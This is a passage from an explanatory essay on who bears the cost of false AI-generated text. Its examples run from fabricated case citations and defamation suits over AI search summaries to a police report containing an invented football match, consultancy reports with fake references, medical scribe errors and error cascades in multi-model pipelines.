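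Clients can lose more than their lawyers, though most of them didn't use a model or read the brief. In January 2026, according to Charlotin's database, a court in Tel Aviv dismissed a claim after the claimant's lawyer cited a fabricated case, and another Israeli court refused to award legal costs to a party that had won. The database doesn't show how much the fabrication contributed to the dismissal. A client may also have to find and pay a new lawyer. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a Californian attorney from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute. People who represent themselves bear the whole loss because they are both the user and the client.

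Generating a fake case takes seconds, but confirming that it doesn't exist takes much longer because one failed search doesn't prove it. Opponents have started asking courts to make the side that cited the fake cases pay for this time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that one attorney had to pay opponents more than $55,000 and was referred to the Alabama State Bar, and that the Californian attorney in Massachusetts had to pay up to $10,000.

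These awards are exceptions. Nearly three-quarters of the US lawyer cases in Vaquill's count have no recorded payment above a dollar, to the court or to anyone else. Opponents of people without lawyers probably recover even less, because those cases often end with a warning and the person may have no money. So the side that did nothing wrong usually pays for the search.

The effect on everyone else waiting for a hearing is harder to establish. The Princeton researchers point out that 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025. UIC Law Library counts just over 220 federal cases with AI hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026, or about one for every 2,900 of those pending. Even if each one took up several days of a judge's time, the average litigant would hardly notice. The larger burden may come from checking sound filings, if judges and clerks feel they now have to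 look up every citation.

The person bound by an order that rests on a false authority is in the worst position. The wife in *Shahid* had spent about 20 months on her petition when the Georgia appeal court ruled in her favour, and the ruling only gave her the right to have it heard again. She also had a lawyer. A person who could not afford an appeal would have remained bound by the original order, which would probably still contain the two invented cases.

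## What happens to people about whom an AI system says something false, and who is liable?

The wife in *Shahid* could read the order that harmed her and appeal it. But a person falsely described in a search summary may not know the summary exists, and often the first sign of it is that a reader who believed it has cancelled something.

### A cancelled concert

The Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac planned for 19 December 2025. People in the community had seen an AI Overview that falsely listed him as a registered sex offender with convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child online. MacIsaac recalls the chief telling him in a message that the community could not have him there "due to your past criminal convictions", according to Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after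 AI wrongly identifies him*. The details came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*.

It is usually difficult to prove why a reader turned someone away, but here the First Nation explained its reasons publicly. Godin reports in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* that it apologised and wrote that its decisions "were based on incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". Google's spokesperson said that the Overview no longer linked MacIsaac to the crimes, and spoke generally of features that "misinterpret web content or miss some context". MacIsaac later complained that Google had never contacted him, apologised or admitted that the statements were untrue.

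He also told CKOM that he feared for his safety when he went on stage a few days later. He has wondered whether the false summary explains why a concert in Mexico fell through earlier that year, but that is only a guess.

In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for 1.5 million Canadian dollars, arguing that the company was liable for publishing the statements and for the Overview's "defective design". He dropped the suit on 29 July, before any court had tested his claims. The notice gives no reason, and neither side answered Ridder's questions for *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). MacIsaac may have settled, or he may have been deterred by the cost of a long case, which he had once said he could not afford.

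### Cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is claiming far more money, and its case is still open. By its account, customers began cancelling contracts late in 2024, and some said they had read on Google that the state's attorney general was suing it. There was no such suit. PPC Land quotes an Overview from September 2024 that described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022. Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google linked to mentioned a suit against it.

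The Wolf River losses described in most detail date from March 2025. One customer ended a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the claim was false, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). A non-profit organisation withdrew from projects worth $174,044, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". Such contracts account for about $388,000 of the harm. The company estimates its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, an amount much harder to trace to particular readers.

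Wolf River also alleges that the falsehood spread beyond the Overviews. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "lawsuit" when someone typed the company's name, and competitors brought up the supposed case with potential customers. Some Overviews advised readers to complain to the attorney general, and several did. Such complaints can make the company look worse to anyone who does check.

Google has more or less admitted the mistake but not liability. It said "with any new technology, mistakes can happen" and that it had "acted quickly to fix it". Yet on 11 November 2025 a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim about the attorney general.

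Wolf River filed the suit in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and Google moved it to federal court. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. At that point, no court had considered whether Google was liable. The Volokh Conspiracy calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones of its kind, because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business.

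### Why the person described is badly placed

In both cases Google's system took reports about one party and attached them to another. Similarly, according to UTS (2026), an AI summary named a Sydney Morning Herald illustrator as the alleged murderer of a three-year-old girl who disappeared in 1970, after the illustrator's credit appeared on a story about her disappearance. People can't protect themselves from this kind of error by getting false web pages taken down, because the pages the system draws on may be accurate.

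They may also look for the error and not find it, because the text changes from one search to the next. One Overview dated the invented suit against Wolf River to 2022, and another to March 2024. Suppose one search in ten for a person's name produces a false accusation. If the person searches five times and the results are independent, there is a 59% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a hundred prospective employers each search once, about ten will see the accusation. A cautious customer might also search for the name together with the word "fraud", which people rarely do when they look themselves up.

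A person who does find the text still has to show that others read it. Google may know who did, but the person described does not, and most readers who are put off will go elsewhere without saying why. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck faced this problem when he sued Google, alleging that its AI products falsely accused him of rape, stalking and other crimes. As evidence that others had received such falsehoods, he cited a statement by Google's AI that it had given them to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the word of an AI he had called a habitual liar. The judge accepted the figure for the time being, because at that stage in Delaware a claim only has to be possible. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) adds that proving who read the statements may be hard. The figure is very likely another hallucination, since a chatbot does not normally have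 access to records of other people's conversations.

Complaining to the company can take weeks. In January 2026, two Munich publishers found Overviews that linked them to fraud, and their lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. The publishers said that a search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

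James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative, alleges a much longer delay. He says that Google's Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence and were still making false claims about him in September 2026, long after he had told the company. A federal judge in Illinois has allowed part of his suit to proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), but Keene has not yet had to prove his allegations.

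Publicity helped MacIsaac, who received offers from around the world after appealing in the press for a lawyer to take his case for free. Someone less well known would probably have received none. American law partly makes up for this by generally requiring private people to show only that the publisher was negligent. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

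### Does it excuse the company that the reader could have checked?

Google's Overviews come with links, and a reader who had opened them might have noticed that the linked pages were about somebody else. Courts punish lawyers who fail to check their citations, but an ordinary reader has no comparable duty to a stranger whose name comes up in a search. If the reader's failure to check excuses the company, the person described may have nobody to hold responsible.

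Liability is simplest to settle when the person who did not check the text is also the one who loses money. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which correctly stated that the airline gave no such refunds after the journey. Moffatt later applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused it.

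Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held that a company must take reasonable care to give its customers accurate information. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link, but it did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. The tribunal therefore found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

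The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have been a language model, since Air Canada never explained how it worked. The reasoning applies to any automated answer, but it relied on the duty of care that the airline owed Moffatt as a customer. MacIsaac was not dealing with Google, so he had to rely on defamation law, which protects a person's reputation against false statements made to others.

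#### The Munich ruling

On 28 May 2026 the court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating the accusations against the two publishers. Someone had searched for the parent company's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme, a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The Overview began with the claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It then listed the features of the supposed scheme and gave advice on dealing with it.

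Google's main defence was that it only displayed other people's information. German courts have long accepted this defence from search engines, holding them liable only if they fail to act after someone points out an obvious violation. The judges therefore first considered whose statement the Overview was. PPC Land reports that they considered it Google's own, because it combined material from several websites in its own words and under its own headings. The Overview, written by a system that only Google controls, also linked the publishers to other companies, a connection found on none of the pages it cited.

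The judges saw no reason to give Overviews the same protection as search results. People could find little on the internet without a search engine, and a search engine could not vet every page it lists, whereas Overviews are an optional extra. The judges were also concerned that if Google was liable only for obvious violations, a falsehood that was not obvious would leave the publishers with no remedy. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the accusation.

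Google's remaining argument was that users could check the links and knew that "AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly", according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). The judges answered that the Overview was a complete statement that readers could understand without opening anything, and that nothing in it suggested it was unreliable. German media law recognises that some people read only the front page, so a newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges treated Overviews the same way. People in Pew's browsing records hardly ever opened a summary's links, which suggests that the judges were right about how people read.

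The court prohibited eight of the ten claims that the parent company had listed, and Google has to pay 80% of the costs. It faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order requires Google to stop making those claims but does not compensate the publishers. It also covers only those claims, so if a different false accusation appears in an Overview, the publishers may have to complain again.

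The ruling is preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal. Not all German courts have ruled the same way. In September 2025 a court in Frankfurt accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false Overview, but rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons because it found the text accurate when read in full. A Berlin court ruled on Overviews in a trademark dispute days after the Munich judgment. The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks the two courts took different approaches but applied the same principle, that a company loses the special protection of a search engine when readers would understand the AI text as its own statement.

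#### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American ruling went the other way a year earlier. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. The summary contained a false accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the suit, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl already knew something about the case and established within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company without a trial, on three grounds.

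Cason first considered whether the summary was defamatory at all. In Georgia a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way. ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information (quoted from her order in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025), and he had seen it make mistakes before. She added that a statement is not defamatory if its reader does not believe it, and Walters had not shown that Riehl believed the summary.

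The ruling on fault could affect more people. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. Cason ruled that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. She also found no negligence. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, attributes that finding to the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations and warn users about them. Cason also held that Walters could not recover damages.

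Walters seems not to have appealed. Adams, writing in Delaware fourteen months later, noted appeals in several other cited cases but none in Walters's.

The result is easy to defend, because the only known reader was not fooled and quickly found the truth. But parts of the reasoning would also apply to readers who believe the answer. If a general warning means that no reasonable person can take a chatbot's answer as fact, then a chatbot's answer can never defame anyone, however many people believe it. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that many would. A company can also almost never know in advance that a particular answer will be false, so if it has to know this to be at fault, it will rarely be liable before someone complains.

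#### How far the two rulings conflict

The Munich judges and Cason disagree less than the results suggest. Both asked how a reader would understand the text, but Cason considered one well-informed journalist, while the Munich judges considered anyone who might search for the publishers. The publishers also wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding the company at fault, whereas Walters wanted damages, for which American law requires fault.

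Cason and the Munich judges disagree most clearly about warnings. Cason counted them in OpenAI's favour, while the Munich judges did not think that a label and some links could shift responsibility to the reader. Much may depend on what the reader sees. Riehl received his warnings during the conversation. Wolf River alleges that people reading the Overviews about it could see a disclaimer only after clicking "Show more", and that the disclaimer described AI as experimental and recommended a professional for legal advice but did not mention that the text might be false. MacIsaac said in the National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) that "small disclaimers aren't what people see" when they type in a name.

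American courts do not have to follow Cason's ruling. Google relied on it in Starbuck's case, but in July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit. In Delaware, a person who sues for defamation does not have to prove that anyone believed the statement. Cason also ruled after the two sides had exchanged evidence, including evidence of which warnings Riehl saw, whereas Adams did not yet know what warnings Google's users had seen. Starbuck's claim about fault is also different, because he says he told Google about the problem before the statements in question appeared. Google may therefore find it harder to argue that it could not have known. Adams's decision only allows the case to continue, and Google can raise its warnings again later.

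Wolf River's case would be a better test, because the company says its customers believed what they read and left. But the case may never produce a ruling. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, expects companies to settle the cases they might lose. Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser. If Brown is right, the published decisions will come mostly from weak cases like *Walters* and will make the law look more favorable to AI companies than the settlements do.

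### Should the law give hallucinations "breathing space"?

Some legal scholars think that AI companies should have more protection than the Munich court gave Google. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for hallucinations. The phrase comes from the US Supreme Court's decisions on free speech. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court reasoned that people who debate public affairs will inevitably get some facts wrong, and that if any honest mistake could make them liable for damages, they would also keep quiet about things that are true. Lidsky and Daves argue that hallucinations are also inevitable, and sometimes even desirable, so the law should not punish every one.

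Under their proposal, a company would count as a distributor of information if it warned users how common hallucinations are and kept search records for a limited time so that people could prove damage to their reputations. American law generally holds a distributor, such as a bookshop, liable only if it knew or had reason to know that it was passing on something defamatory. Users who carelessly repeated a hallucination would be treated like a journalist who relies on a bad source.

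AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, defends *Walters* on similar grounds. It argues that the ruling gives companies a reason to warn users and try to reduce errors, and that a victim has a better chance of winning against a newspaper that prints the falsehood. The second argument applies only when someone else publishes the falsehood. Wolf River's customers published nothing, and people are free to cancel a contract or a concert because of something they read, so in cases like these the AI company is often the only realistic defendant.

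The premise that hallucinations are inevitable is also doubtful, because a system can decline to answer when it is unsure, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A search engine can even more easily show no Overview, so a reader who searches for a fiddler's criminal record would get the ordinary results. Google can run a search engine without writing its own summary of whether a named person is a sex offender, whereas newspapers can't report the news without risking some mistakes.

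Even if some errors are inevitable, that doesn't mean the person described should bear the loss. Howard Winkler, a Canadian defamation lawyer, told the National Post that compensating the people Google harms "is – and should be – a cost of doing business". Google can spread the cost of errors across all the search pages it earns money from, but MacIsaac could not spread the loss of a concert. Warnings also do little for the person described, who benefits only if readers act on them.

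Treating AI companies as distributors creates a further difficulty because it depends on notice. Notice works reasonably well for a web page, which stays the same until somebody changes it. In early 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered Google to pay a businessman 1.5 million Canadian dollars because it kept listing a page that falsely accused him of child molestation, even after he sent proof. Everyone could tell which page he meant. An Overview may be gone by the time Google investigates, and may come back in different words. The person also has to know about the falsehood before giving notice. A distributor rule would therefore protect people best against stable, visible falsehoods, and falsehoods in AI text are often hard to see or quick to change.

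Full liability also has drawbacks. If Google had to pay for every false accusation, it would probably stop summarising accusations, including true ones. A homeowner about to sign a contract with a dishonest builder would lose a useful warning. The loss would be modest for search, where users would still have the links, but greater for a chatbot that works without them. The case for excusing some errors from liability is therefore stronger for a chatbot answering a question about a politician's record than for an Overview about a private person's supposed crimes.

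The duty to keep records would be useful under either rule. With such records, Starbuck would not have had to ask a chatbot how many people it had misinformed, and Wolf River might be able to show how many potential customers had read about the invented lawsuit before going elsewhere. But the people who had searched would lose some privacy, since a court might want to know who they were.

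## What happens when officials and clinicians act on false AI text?

The people who cancelled MacIsaac's concert relied on an AI Overview that carried Google's label. Officials more often act on a document that a colleague compiled, where a sentence from a chatbot can look the same as one from a witness or a police database. In the best-documented case, police in Birmingham, England, were advising on whether Israeli football fans could attend a match, and their evidence included an earlier match that Microsoft's Copilot had invented.

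### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police at first planned for away fans to attend. The force changed its mind after reading official Dutch reports and holding a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders, who had policed serious disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, advised Aston Villa not to give Maccabi any tickets.

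The advice caused an outcry, and the Prime Minister called it wrong. The group agreed to reconsider the question on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing. The resulting report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. There was no such match, as a quick look at West Ham's results would have shown. West Ham did play at home that evening, but against the Greek club Olympiacos and in a different competition.

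Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces, investigated for the government. Cooke (2026) recounts in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that someone at the force told inspectors the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

On 1 December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told Parliament that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told MPs that the force did not use AI, and blamed "one individual doing one Google search", according to a Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). Six days later he wrote to the MPs that the match had come from Copilot.

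The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that nobody had told Guildford about the apparently unauthorised use of Copilot before he gave evidence in January. But others in the force knew by then, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, so the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons she no longer had confidence in him. He stepped down the same month, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026).

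### Did the invented match cause the ban?

The dates suggest that the West Ham match did not lead to the ban. The group advised the ban eight days before it received the report containing the match. Cooke reviewed recordings of the earlier meetings and found that the police had not mentioned the match in their briefings. Maccabi had also announced on 20 October that it would decline any tickets for its fans, so the second meeting could hardly have changed who attended. Cooke does think the senior commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they settled on their recommendation. His letter does not date the Copilot search, so the match may have influenced them.

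The match was also only one of eight errors that Cooke listed in the written report.

| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Netherlands deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said 1,200, and that 5,000 was the figure for a match in Paris |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
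| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
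| Several officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke traced only the first of these to AI. Some of the others look just like hallucinations but may have ordinary explanations. For example, an officer could have misheard the figure of 5,000 during the video call, and Guildford later called it a "professional assumption". Nobody can settle what the Dutch commanders said, because the call was not recorded and the officer on it disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

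Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced both the recommendation and how strongly the police presented it. The table supports this, because seven of the eight errors made the fans or the disorder look worse, and careless mistakes should sometimes make a threat look smaller. The eighth, the West Ham sentence, mentions no trouble, although Computing describes the match as part of the police's case. The police also asked only the Dutch about Maccabi's fans, though the club had since played in other countries, and consulted local Jewish representatives only after making the recommendation.

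The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential material suggesting that some of the key claims about Amsterdam, like the invented West Ham match, began with a Copilot query. Some AI-sourced information was already in a letter that the commander in charge sent to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The letter included the claims that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities. The committee does not specify which of the letter's claims came from Copilot, but a review by the national football policing unit had identified Amsterdam as the "tipping point" in the force's thinking. The West Ham match may have become famous mainly because it was the easiest claim to disprove.

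The police might well have recommended a ban without any AI. They had credible intelligence that some local people were being urged to "arm themselves" before the match, and both Cooke and the committee accept that the risk was real. Confirmation bias therefore explains more of the recommendation than Copilot does. It also helps explain why officers didn't catch the false AI text, since they already believed the fans were dangerous and had little reason to look up a detail that fit that belief.

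### Everyone who could have caught it

The force had an intelligence unit whose job included validating such material, but some of the information never passed through it. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Mahmood told the Commons that the council made the decision on the safety group's advice, and that the group had acted on the police's recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group should have challenged the police, because the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards.

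The elected police commissioner, Simon Foster, also had a chance to catch the errors. He told MPs that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it.

One officer told Cooke's team that the force had based its main media messages on the written report. In November the force repeated to MPs the claim that 500 to 600 fans had targeted Muslim communities. The errors became public after someone leaked the report and *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about it. The safety group could have asked them in October.

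In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, announced an investigation into five people. IOPC (2026) reports indications that three of them may have committed gross misconduct: Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. None of the five will necessarily face disciplinary proceedings, and the investigators had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

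The inspectorate published its final report in September. It recommends that chief constables introduce checks on any intelligence produced with AI, and that members of safety groups declare when they have used AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The second measure would have helped in Birmingham only if the person who ran the search had declared using AI. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work.

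### Reports that governments commission and publish

Outsiders can check the references in a published report but usually cannot see a police briefing. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments. Consultants have had the same trouble with their own publications, including a report on AI that Hale (2026) describes in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of hallucinations*.

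In the best-known government case, Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars to review the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

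The department replaced the review in early October, about three months after first publishing it. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a model from OpenAI, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge pointed out that Deloitte had replaced some of the invented references with several real ones each, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. If he is right, the new references make the review look better supported without showing how Deloitte reached its conclusions. The invented quotation was arguably more serious than the nonexistent books, because the case concerned an earlier automated welfare scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from claimants, and the quotation could have misled readers about the legal limits on such a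 system.

Another Deloitte report, a plan for staffing the health system in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, cost nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. The province released it in May 2025, and in November *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that it cited several papers that did not exist. One supposedly examined whether a scheme to retain rural nurses was worth its cost. Martha MacLeod, a nursing researcher whom the plan named as an author of that paper, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one.

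Deloitte stood by the plan's recommendations and said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of citations. False citations still matter to a health official deciding whether to pay nurses to stay, because the citation was the reason to believe the claim. The false references remained for six months in a document meant to guide staffing, though this doesn't establish that any hiring decision depended on them.

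South Africa caught its error sooner. In April 2026 the government published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. The news outlet News24 found that some of the academic works it cited did not exist, and the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft within weeks. Malatsi thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Because the policy was still a draft, the government had not yet regulated anyone under it. The main harm was delay and lost time for people who had started to prepare comments.

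An academic and two news organisations found these errors after officials had accepted the documents. Like the researchers who audited scientific papers, they could start with the references, which are easy to check. A report can also contain an invented summary of what jobseekers or nurses told the consultants, which an outsider would find much harder to check.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note. Typically, a speech-to-text system transcribes the recording, and a language model then turns the transcript into a note. Either step can add something that nobody said.

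A transcription system can invent a sentence even though it has the recording. Whisper, a widely used system that OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text from the internet. It predicts the transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the words it has already written. Clear speech largely determines what comes next, but during a long pause or a burst of noise, the system has little speech to go on and may continue with words that commonly follow in its training text. Some of its inventions resemble the sign-off of an online video, perhaps because it learned from captions.

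Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in 2023 and reported in *Careless Whisper* that roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences absent from the audio. About 38% of these inventions could do harm, for instance by adding violence or a false detail about somebody's health or relationships. The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 1.2% for others. This difference fits the explanation above, since people with aphasia tend to pause longer. The system therefore worked worse for people who were more likely to be patients.

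These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The recordings were research interviews, not medical consultations, and OpenAI has since released newer transcription models. The study still matters for medicine because companies had already built products on Whisper. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used an AI scribe from one such company, Nabla. The tool deleted the original audio, which the company said was for data safety. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but a doctor who doubts a sentence can then check it only against memory.

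AI can also introduce errors when it turns a transcript into notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare AI-written notes with consultation transcripts. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% were hallucinated, and the clinicians classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.45% of what the transcripts contained.

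Because each note has many sentences, a rate of 1.47% meant about 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note across the study's 450 notes, and about one major hallucination for every five notes. That average includes experimental versions of the system that performed badly, and the researchers cut major errors substantially by changing the instructions. Several of them worked for Tortus, a company that makes an AI scribe, so they had an interest in showing that such errors can be controlled. The study also began with transcripts, so it did not count any sentences that speech recognition might have invented.

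Ontario's Auditor General (2026) reported less favourable results after examining how a government agency had tested 20 AI scribes before approving them for doctors. In simulated consultations, nine of the scribes invented information, 12 recorded the wrong drug and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health. These figures count products that made at least one such mistake, so they do not give an error rate per note, but they show that the mistakes were not confined to one supplier. The accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of the agency's scoring, so a scribe could do badly on accuracy and still be approved.

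Doctors are supposed to read and correct each draft, which should remove some of these errors. The doctor was in the room, so is better placed than a police commander to notice an invented sentence. But checking every line uses up some of the time the scribe saves, and drafts may be hardest to check at the end of a long day, when the doctor has begun to mix up the consultations.

#### A diagnosis from nowhere

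There are fewer records of harm to patients than of errors. In July 2025, *Fortune* reported that a London man without diabetes had received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, produced a summary for his medical record that wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease. The summary also named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

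A member of staff had noticed the mistakes and corrected them. According to the NHS practice, that person then got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one, so the false text entered the record despite the check. The practice called it a one-off human error. That fairly describes the last step, but the employee could save an invented diagnosis only because the tool had written one.

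The man apparently suffered no physical injury. Few worse cases are known, but some may have gone unrecognized. If a patient gets the wrong drug because of a hallucination in a note, an investigator without the recording may see only a note with a doctor's name on it and assume the doctor made the mistake.

### Why a second reader often does not help

Official formats make it hard to see where a sentence came from. In the Birmingham report, a line from Copilot appeared in the same typeface as information from the Dutch police. The London patient's summary was filed among records that doctors had written. Readers who distrust chatbots cannot tell which lines to doubt unless they know which ones a chatbot wrote.

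Multiple approvals can also make a document seem better checked than it is. Suppose four people read a document, and each has a 50% chance of catching an error if they check for it. If all four check independently, the error gets past them about 6% of the time. If only the first checks and the other three rely on that check, it gets past them 50% of the time, even though all four approved the document. Birmingham was closer to the second case. The safety group trusted the police, the commissioner trusted the chief constable, and the chief constable trusted what his staff had told him about a Google search.

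Nobody in the safety group had an opposing lawyer's incentive to challenge the evidence, and the police did not show Maccabi's supporters the report about them. Patients can often ask to see their records, but most have no reason to read a note after a routine appointment. The man in London learned of the false diabetes diagnosis because it triggered an invitation. He would not have received a letter if the summary had left out a real diagnosis instead.

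## What happens when another program acts on the text?

The police commanders and doctors who relied on false AI text had a chance to read it, but in a pipeline of programs there may be no human reader.

Suppose the letting agent's firm automates its checks on tenants. One program summarises the public records and falsely writes that a court evicted the applicant. A second program reads the summary and enters 1 under "evictions" on a form. A third turns the form into a score of 540. A fourth compares the score with the landlord's minimum of 600 and emails a rejection. The last three programs work as intended. But the form omits the claim about the court, and the score doesn't show that an eviction was counted, so anyone who inspects the last step will find only that 540 is less than 600.

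The form also has no way to record doubt. If the summary had read "a court may have evicted him", the second program would probably still have entered 1, while a careful landlord reading the summary might have asked about it.

### How a wrong figure turns into a conclusion

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) follows errors through a pipeline that writes financial reports. One model plays four roles in turn, with different instructions for each. The researcher copies figures from company filings, which the other roles don't see. The analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, the writer turns these into a few hundred words of prose, and the reviewer checks that the prose is consistent.

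In one example, a researcher program gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst program uses the false figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%. A writer program then reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chains, and a reviewer program approves the report. Anyone with the filing could have corrected the first figure in seconds. To correct the 8.3%, they would first have to work out which figures it came from, and the supply-chain explanation contains no figure to check against the filing.

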